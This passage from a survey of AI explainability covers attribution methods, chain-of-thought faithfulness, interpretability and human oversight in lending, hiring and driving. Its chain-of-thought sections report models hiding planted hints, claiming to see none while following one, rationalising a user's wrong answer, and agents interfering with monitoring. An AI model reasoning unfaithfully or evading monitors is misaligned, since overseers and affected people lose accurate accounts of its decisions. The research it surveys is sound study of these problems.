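*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another measure, which checks whether the shares add up to the change in the output. Methods built to have this property pass automatically, so the measure is of little use in judging them.

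*FairFRESH* (2026), which presents a system that recommends food to households, has a milder form of the same problem. It compares the Shapley values of the system's components with the loss in quality when each component is removed, and reports a correlation of 0.76 across 500 households. But the Shapley calculation and the test remove components in the same way, and the paper acknowledges that the result does not establish causal faithfulness in a stronger sense.

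A more demanding test gave weaker results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calculated attributions for 116 internal features of a language model, then altered the features and measured the effects. The importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with those effects. Neither method significantly predicted whether a feature would push the output up or down. In the simpler of two set-ups, the weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

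*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces such failures to how the methods work. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes to the input, while people usually ask about larger ones. Methods that delete or replace inputs may give the model cases unlike anything in its training data, and how it responds to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

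Someone who learns that low income counted against them will probably conclude that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot in general support this kind of conclusion.

Two models can attribute the same number of points to an applicant's income even though a raise would increase the score under one and lower it under the other. Suppose both models use only income, and both give 50 points at a reference income of €60,000 and 30 points to an applicant who earns €40,000. The attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets −20 in both models. In the first model, the score rises steadily by a point for every €1,000, so a raise to €45,000 would bring the applicant to 35 points. In the second, the score falls to 25 points at €45,000 before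 climbing to 50 at €60,000, so the same raise would leave the applicant with 25 points.

The theorem says that such pairs exist for any two ways the output might behave near the applicant. It rests on three assumptions:

- The shares add up to the difference from the reference, and when a model merely sums separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet this condition.
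- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks can.
- The reference includes values some distance from the applicant's.

Someone who has only the attribution and must decide which behaviour the model has then faces this limit:

worst-case chance of recognising the first + worst-case chance of recognising the second ≤ 1

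A coin toss already reaches 1, since it has an even chance of being right in either case.

Explanation methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They raised and lowered one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the effects. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and at detecting whether the input mattered much. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

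The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their output changes at the same rate everywhere. Gradients also work if the change is small enough. The most practical way to test a change in any other model is to run it on the changed input. A bank that wants to know whether a raise to 45 would help can run the model with an income of 45. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a noticeable effect from a suspicious ten-pixel patch more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply.

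The theorem is less of a problem for a refusal notice that only reports how an applicant fell short of a reference. The −20 correctly describes that gap under both models, but it becomes misleading when the applicant treats it as advice.

### What one explanation reveals about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked whether an explanation of one decision tells people anything substantial about the model beyond that decision. Faithfulness alone doesn't ensure this. For example, if a bank explained a score of 25 by repeating that the score was 25, the explanation would be faithful but uninformative.

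Their definition starts with every model that the recipient considers possible. Learning the applicant's score rules out the models that would have given a different score, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than they were before it. The measure of flexibility is called Rademacher complexity:

R = average of [ max over f of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

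Here x₁ to xₙ are random cases, each σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1, and f is the remaining model that best matches those labels. If the models left after the explanation can still match random labels as well as before, the explanation has barely narrowed down how the model treats anyone else.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Its slopes are limited and change gradually, at least near the case |
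| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Rule that holds for most similar people | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function | The score cannot change too steeply, or no smaller change would alter the decision |

If the bank says that an income of 65 would have secured approval, a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse the applicant at 64 and at 66. By contrast, the loan rule refuses everyone with an income of 40 or less and a debt above 10. That statement covers a range of people, so it is informative about any model for which it is true.

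The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since SHAP uses the model's output for the whole population. SHAP can be uninformative even for an additive model if each curve can have any number of steps, though anyone who has the curves can read them instead of using SHAP.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues concede that accurate image classifiers can have limited curvature, so "simple" in their title covers much more than scorecards, and that their framework cannot yet measure how informative an explanation is. But people who receive an explanation usually have no assurance that the model is simple in the required sense. Practical counterfactual programs don't offer the stronger guarantee either, because they search for a nearby change without proving that it is the nearest.

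Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth a model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for inputs close to the applicant's. They find it hard to imagine that current methods would satisfy the AI Act without some such measure.

### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

These limits leave a lender with choices, and Bordt and colleagues argue that the lender will make them in its own interest. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults, from adversarial ones, such as a lender answering a customer who may contest its decision. The lender wants an explanation that nobody can challenge. It chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings, and often the reference data, and it can defend many different choices as reasonable.

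On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A bank could pick a harmless one without saying anything false, like the lender in the earlier example who never mentioned the effect of gender. Researchers have also shown that providers can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated black box generally has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner cannot show that the bank gave the wrong one. This seems too strong, because an examiner could still reject a reason based on an input the model never uses. The claim is fair, though, when two methods divide responsibility differently among inputs that all affected the decision.

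Their remedy is to let examiners test the system itself. An examiner must run the model on chosen cases even to check whether an explanation matches it. With that access, the examiner can test for discrimination directly and doesn't need the bank's explanation. This is a strong argument for audits, but it does not help a refused applicant, who has no such access and still needs to know what to correct or contest.

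### Uses for an imperfect explanation

Even Bordt and colleagues accept that computed explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery. A developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for instance by removing a highlighted object from an image and running the model again. If the explanation is wrong, the developer loses some time, but an applicant who acts on a wrong explanation may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

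*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. More agreement would make the signals easier to use, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Monitoring is another reasonable use. A bank can apply the same method, settings and reference group every month and investigate if the average share of one input suddenly doubles. Such a change is worth investigating even if the shares are not uniquely correct.

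Fixed protocols could also limit a lender's discretion in explaining decisions to customers. A regulator could specify the method and the reference group in advance, and require lenders to report both as the checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes. This would stop a lender from trying several methods and sending the customer the most convenient explanation, though the lender would still choose the model.

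### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the AI Act's duties. They interpreted Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision, as requiring explanations to be faithful, stable and short. They drew up separate lists of requirements for Articles 13 and 14, on instructions and human oversight, and for Article 11, on technical documentation. They then scored each method from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for the required qualities.

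SHAP came first under all three headings. It scored 0.80 for Article 86, while Anchors, a method that finds short rules, scored 0.68. LIME would score 0.40 by the same formula. Changing the weight of the legal requirements by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings.

The marks are less reliable. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised them all using published evaluations. The researchers say the scores are relative and don't prove legal compliance. SHAP received 5 out of 5 both for including every input that matters and for including no others, on the assumption that its values are calculated exactly. Those two marks are hard to reconcile with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP was close to guessing at whether an input affects the output near a particular case. If both marks were 3 instead, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall to 0.67, just below that of Anchors.

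## Can an AI system explain itself, or be read from the inside?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can give a fluent answer to "Why did you refuse this applicant?", and some driving models now write a reason for each manoeuvre. These explanations are easier to read than a heat map or a list of how much each input contributed, but they can sound plausible without describing how the model reached its decision. Some researchers are studying the parts of neural networks to find out what each one computes, and they can sometimes check a model's written explanation against its internal computation.

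### Text written before the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Developers now train many models to write at length before they answer, and this preliminary text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

Suppose the bank gives a language model the loan rule and the refused applicant's details. The model writes "20 + 40 − 15 − 10 − 10 = 25, which is below 50" and then refuses the loan. The 25 was part of the model's input when it produced the refusal, so the sum may well have been the cause. But the whole network runs for every token, and it may have settled on "refuse" before writing any arithmetic. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites experiments in which models settled on an answer before writing their reasoning.

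Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful, which need different tests:

- The trace justifies an answer the model had already reached. Testers plant something that sways the answer and see whether the trace mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't describe that computation. Testers damage the trace and see whether the answers get worse.
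- The exact wording carries information that a human reader cannot see. Testers reword the trace without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops.

For the loan, a tester could change the 25 in the trace to 55 and let the model continue. If the model still refused the application, the decision probably did not depend on the sum.

### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues cast doubt on models' explanations of their own answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model reasoning questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was A. In another, the user mentioned which answer they thought was right. Across 13 tasks, the bias lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step reasoning hardly ever mentioned the bias and instead gave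 other grounds for the answer it favoured.

Those models predate the training that produces long reasoning traces. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two newer ones in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then looked only at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer:

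admission rate = changed answers whose trace mentions the hint / all answers changed by the hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the researchers trained models with rewards for using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question and then followed one.

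Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had earlier compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

| Study | Model | Influenced answers where the model mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
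| Anthropic (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Training a model to reason seems to help a good deal. But the same model scored 59% in one study and 39% in another, so none of these figures is a fixed property of a model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the rate varies with where and how the cue reaches the model. The scoring method also matters, since Young classified the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

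Young's keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. This is Young's most worrying result for a refused borrower, because a bank would normally base what it sends the customer on the final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a reasoning trace can be faithful even if it omits the hint. The steps in the trace may all have contributed to the answer, in which case the trace is incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about the model, but it doesn't help the bank much, because the tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer. A factor that turned an approval into a refusal is a principal reason by any ordinary standard.

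Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary questions instead. For example, they asked models whether one thing is bigger than another, then whether the second is bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes both times, with a sensible-looking argument for each. Reasoning models did better than others but still sometimes contradicted themselves.

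The best evidence in favour of self-explanation comes from a different kind of test. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had one set of models predict how another model would answer a changed version of a question, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. They measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanation put right:

share fixed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

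If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has fixed a third of the errors. Across the models studied, the share ranged from 11% to 36.5%, and tests using reasoning traces supported the same conclusion. An applicant who asks what would happen if their income were higher wants this kind of prediction. The explanations therefore carry real information, though even the best left about two thirds of the errors uncorrected.

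### The newest models

Developers' reports suggest that reasoning traces are becoming less useful. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, it can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is better at controlling what its traces contain when told to. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although the traces were still legible. Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in its more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that the companies' methods differ too much for direct comparison.

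People also can no longer assume that an AI system's reasoning will be readable. When OpenAI published an account of agents that had interfered with its monitoring, it included plain-language translations beside the agents' original reasoning.

Most customers never see a model's original reasoning. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested in October whether eleven leading models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, could state which supplied information they had used. The providers did not show the models' reasoning, so the researchers had to work from the final text. A bank that rents such a model would be in the same position unless it negotiated better access.

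### Language models as lenders and recruiters

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes two ways a lender could use a language model. The model can act as a translator, putting into prose a ranking of factors from another method such as SHAP, or as an autonomous explainer, which has to infer the ranking itself.

A bank can check a translator by comparing each letter with the ranking it was based on, though any fault in the ranking will carry over into the letter. An autonomous explainer is riskier because it was trained on a great deal of text about lending in general. It could write a convincing letter about short job tenure even if the lending rule doesn't use job tenure. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an ungrounded account of a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one because it is so fluent.

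Better writing does not solve this problem. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model tuned to decide mortgage applications and explain the results. The model was nearly as accurate as XGBoost and more accurate than GPT-5. Underwriters and prospective borrowers rated its explanations above an untuned model's on measures including clarity and trust, but these ratings show only how plausible the explanations seemed.

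When a language model makes the decision itself, it is hard even to identify the factors it used. The official commentary on Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires reasons from a credit scoring system to "relate only to those factors actually scored". A scorecard lists those factors, but a language model that reads a whole application might respond to anything in it, including the applicant's name or spelling.

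*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and found racial bias whose direction reversed between model generations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of black and female candidates. The models could infer race even from a candidate's college, and their reasoning traces showed no sign of the bias. Both studies detected bias by changing the input and comparing decisions, which a rejected candidate cannot do.

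*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make its decisions less accurate. An employer that asks for reasons only after a complaint may therefore get an account of a decision that the model would not make again.

### Cars that give reasons

In 2023 the London company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, a model trained on recordings of expert drivers describing what they were doing and why as they drove. LINGO-1 could comment on a drive and answer questions about it, but it didn't control the car, so it was commenting on decisions it hadn't made. LINGO-2, which followed in 2024, both drives and comments, and a passenger can give it instructions in words. Using one model for both makes the commentary more likely to match the driving, but the two could still come from largely separate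 calculations inside the model.

The chip company Nvidia links a model's written reasoning to its driving more deliberately in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). *Training Cars to Reason* describes how the model takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, the car's recent movements and any text commands, then produces reasoning text and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. Nvidia built a training set in which each text links a driving decision to its cause in the scene, using automatic labelling with human checks. It then trained the model further by trial and error, rewarding it when the manoeuvre in its text matched its path and when a separate AI model rated the reasoning highly. By Nvidia's measure, this further training improved the agreement between text and path by 37%.

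Suppose the text reads "slow down for the cyclist". The reward for agreement depends on whether the path slows down, not on whether the cyclist is the reason. A model could choose the path first, describe it afterwards and still earn the reward. The other reward favours reasons that a second model rates as convincing, so it again measures plausibility.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the reasoning a driving model writes affects the path it plans. The researchers trained models to write their reasoning before planning, then removed different parts of the information available to the planner. Planning got much worse without information about the car's own motion and route, but hardly changed without the reasoning. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was largely a by-product of training.

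Another study from the same year, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that models often gave plausible answers about a scene even when the images were badly degraded or missing. The models apparently relied on general knowledge of roads and on clues in the question.

Neither study tested Wayve's or Nvidia's models, so the reasons those models give may have more effect on how they drive. Outsiders could test this on Nvidia's Alpamayo, which Nvidia's *LLM Info* describes as an open family of models, with versions up to Alpamayo 2 Super. A tester could replace "pedestrian crossing" in the reasoning with "road clear", keep the same video, and see whether the car still plans to brake. Until someone reports such a test, Nvidia's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* goes too far in claiming that the text enables safety auditing. A stored reasoning trace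 would still be useful after a crash, since an end-to-end model otherwise leaves no labels to examine. An investigator should treat it like a driver's statement and check it against the sensor data.

### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by breaking it into components that are easier to understand than the whole. The obvious components are the network's neurons, its small units, but Anthropic (2023) thought them a poor choice because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

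Many researchers turned to features instead. In practice a concept often behaves roughly like a direction in the space of all the neurons' outputs, as *J-Space* explains, so a feature is a pattern across many neurons. A common way to find features is to train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder:

f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Vf + c

Here a is the list of outputs at one point in the original network, and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. The second network tries to rebuild a from f, and â is its attempt. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

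|a − â|² + λ × Σ f

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so most features are zero for any given input. People or another language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces several circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer.

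The presence of a Texas feature does not prove that the answer depended on it, any more than a box around a pedestrian proves that a car braked for them. To test whether it did, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows what happens when the supposed cause changes.

They also used the method to check a reasoning trace. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, and presented this as an ordinary step in the calculation. The circuit showed that the model had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. On an easier problem, with a square root the model could calculate, the internal steps matched the written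 ones.

This is detailed evidence about single answers, but the researchers needed hours to understand a circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the circuit covered only part of the computation.

### Neurons reconsidered

Sparse autoencoders take extra work to train and may misrepresent a model, because they only approximate its internal activations. Several groups have therefore gone back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons and found that these circuits were no larger than those built from learned features.

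Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

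Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the tested layers increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so relatively few neurons mattered for any one token. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

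The evidence is less encouraging for large models, because someone explaining a decision has more neurons to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that bigger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, yet the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

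*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts look unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so an auditor is unlikely to find the reason for a decision in one place.

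Readable labels still need testing. A neuroscience study put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs of people, because the standard statistics produced false positives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative, much as the sanity checks did for heat maps.

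### What this can establish about one decision

Testing a specific suspicion is the most useful thing an investigator can now do. Karvonen and Marks found the directions that represented race and gender inside their hiring models and neutralised them while the models read each résumé. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The same intervention on one résumé would show whether the candidate's result changed when the model could no longer use its representation of race. If the result changed, the investigator would have good evidence that race mattered, even if it never appeared in the reasoning trace.

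A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model might represent race in other ways that the intervention missed. The test also does not produce the full list of reasons that a refusal letter needs, because the investigator has to suspect a reason before testing for it. When a large language model refuses a loan, nobody can yet identify all the principal reasons by examining the model and be confident that none is missing.

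Reading a model from the inside also requires its weights. A bank with an open model has them, but a bank that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not, and neither does the applicant. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether the neuron results hold for the laboratories' own unpublished designs. The volume of material is another obstacle, since Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can activate thousands to millions of features, many of them about syntax or other irrelevant matters. A lender could sort through these for a lawsuit or an audit, but hardly for every loan it refuses.

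Audits of whole models look more practical. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models. A supervisor could make the same comparison on an open model that a bank had adapted for lending. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

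Developers already use these methods in their own safety assessments, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6. The public authorities in the cases described earlier did not use them. Investigators in Tempe and San Francisco worked from logs and hand-written rules, New York's financial regulator ran a regression, and the Viennese court asked an expert for a formula. The credit and data protection laws that mandate explanations do not require anyone to examine a network's internals either. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not trade scrutability for capability. A court that wanted to use this kind of evidence would need the exact model and input, an expert independent of the company, and some way to judge how often the expert's method finds a cause that isn't there.

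## Do explanations help people catch or contest a wrong decision?

In most experiments, people in a loan officer's position who saw the reasons for a score were worse at noticing when it was wrong than banks and lawmakers often assume. Banks and lawmakers also often assume that a refused applicant who gets those reasons can challenge the refusal. There is less evidence about applicants, and the debate is largely about what they need besides a reason.

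### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people to see whether a readable model makes its users better at spotting its errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the loan rule, was a weighted sum. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's prediction. Some got a version with eight inputs instead of two. All groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

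People who saw the two-input formula were better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But this didn't help them use it. The model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the people it was advising, and those who could see the short formula followed it no more closely than those with the eight-input black box. One of the experiments measured this with a number called the weight of advice:

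weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway towards the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the short formula and the long black box.

A more worrying result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. People who saw the formula could have spotted the overpricing, yet they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

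Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. Two of the experiments support this. When participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The formula also didn't make them significantly worse when a red message warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more, whether or not they could see the formula.

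### Explanations that make people agree

Many earlier studies had found that people decide better when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in almost all of those studies the system was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would therefore have improved their results. In one study of predicting loan defaults, people with the model's help scored 0.68 on a scale where people alone scored 0 and the model alone scored 1, so they did worse than the model alone.

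Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

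People working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects nearly cancelled out.

A pilot study with beer reviews suggests how explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive, highlighting the praise encourages the reader to stop before the complaint. Highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but they did slightly better overall when they saw the evidence for only one. Bansal and colleagues then showed evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure, which did not significantly improve accuracy either.

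### Making people think first

People may not examine explanations very closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, propose that people decide whether to follow a system based on a general impression of its competence. On this view, adding an explanation can make the system seem more competent, whatever the explanation contains.

They tested ways of making people think harder, using 199 online workers and a task about food. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one with its estimated saving in carbohydrates and its similarity in flavour. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others worked under one of three conditions:

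- They made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

As a group, these three designs significantly reduced people's tendency to accept wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so an employer that adopted one would probably see uneven results.

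A bank could make loan officers record their own view before they see the score. This would take time, and someone would have to check that officers weren't entering a token answer just to get to the score. The delay alone rules out this approach for a safety driver. No driver or remote operator could have read an explanation in the last second before the Tempe crash, or in the instant before the Cruise taxi moved off again.

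None of these three studies included drivers, remote operators or loan officers. People who make the same kind of decision every day may be better than online workers at noticing an unusual case, or they may be worse because they have stopped looking for one.

### When people improve on the model

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Both analyses put results from different tasks on one scale:

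g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and the full formula for g includes a correction for small samples.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
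| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people working with AI do better at a task than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

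Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. Both tasks used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice.

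Some arithmetic shows how demanding that judgement is. In a yes-or-no decision, overruling the model corrects a wrong answer but spoils a right one. An overseer therefore improves on the model only if

share of wrong answers overruled / share of right answers overruled > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

If a model is right 73% of the time, the overseer must be 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one for overrides to correct as many errors as they introduce. At 95% accuracy, the overseer must be 19 times as likely. An explanation that reduces the overrule rates for wrong and right answers by the same proportion does not change the ratio between them.

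The 2026 analysis seems more encouraging. Compared with working alone, people improved more when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because they did not correct for making many comparisons, and studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

The result is also compatible with over-reliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. If the person adopts the AI's answer in a random half of cases, they are right 70% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to adopt it in three quarters of cases, their accuracy rises to 75%, but they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, because they now accept three quarters of them instead of half.

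Explanations help when the reader has relevant knowledge that isn't in the model and has time to use it. A doctor could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because medical knowledge contradicted it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw the large weight on bathrooms in their own formula, realised which apartments the model would get wrong, and built their test around them. This is closer to a validator's job than a loan officer's, since a validator examines the model once, carefully, and doesn't have to approve its next hundred decisions.

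The experiments score people on accuracy, so they also leave out an important use of explanations, which is to let people object to a factor behind a decision. A Dutch caseworker who had seen that citizenship was raising a family's risk score could have objected even if the score predicted errors well. Experiments in which people guess apartment prices cannot show whether busy officials would notice such a factor or speak up about it.

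### Knowing a reason and showing it was wrong

A bank that tells a refused applicant about a missed payment has given them a reason for the refusal. To show that the refusal was wrong, the applicant also needs evidence, such as proof that they paid on time or grounds for thinking that the bank has misjudged people like them.

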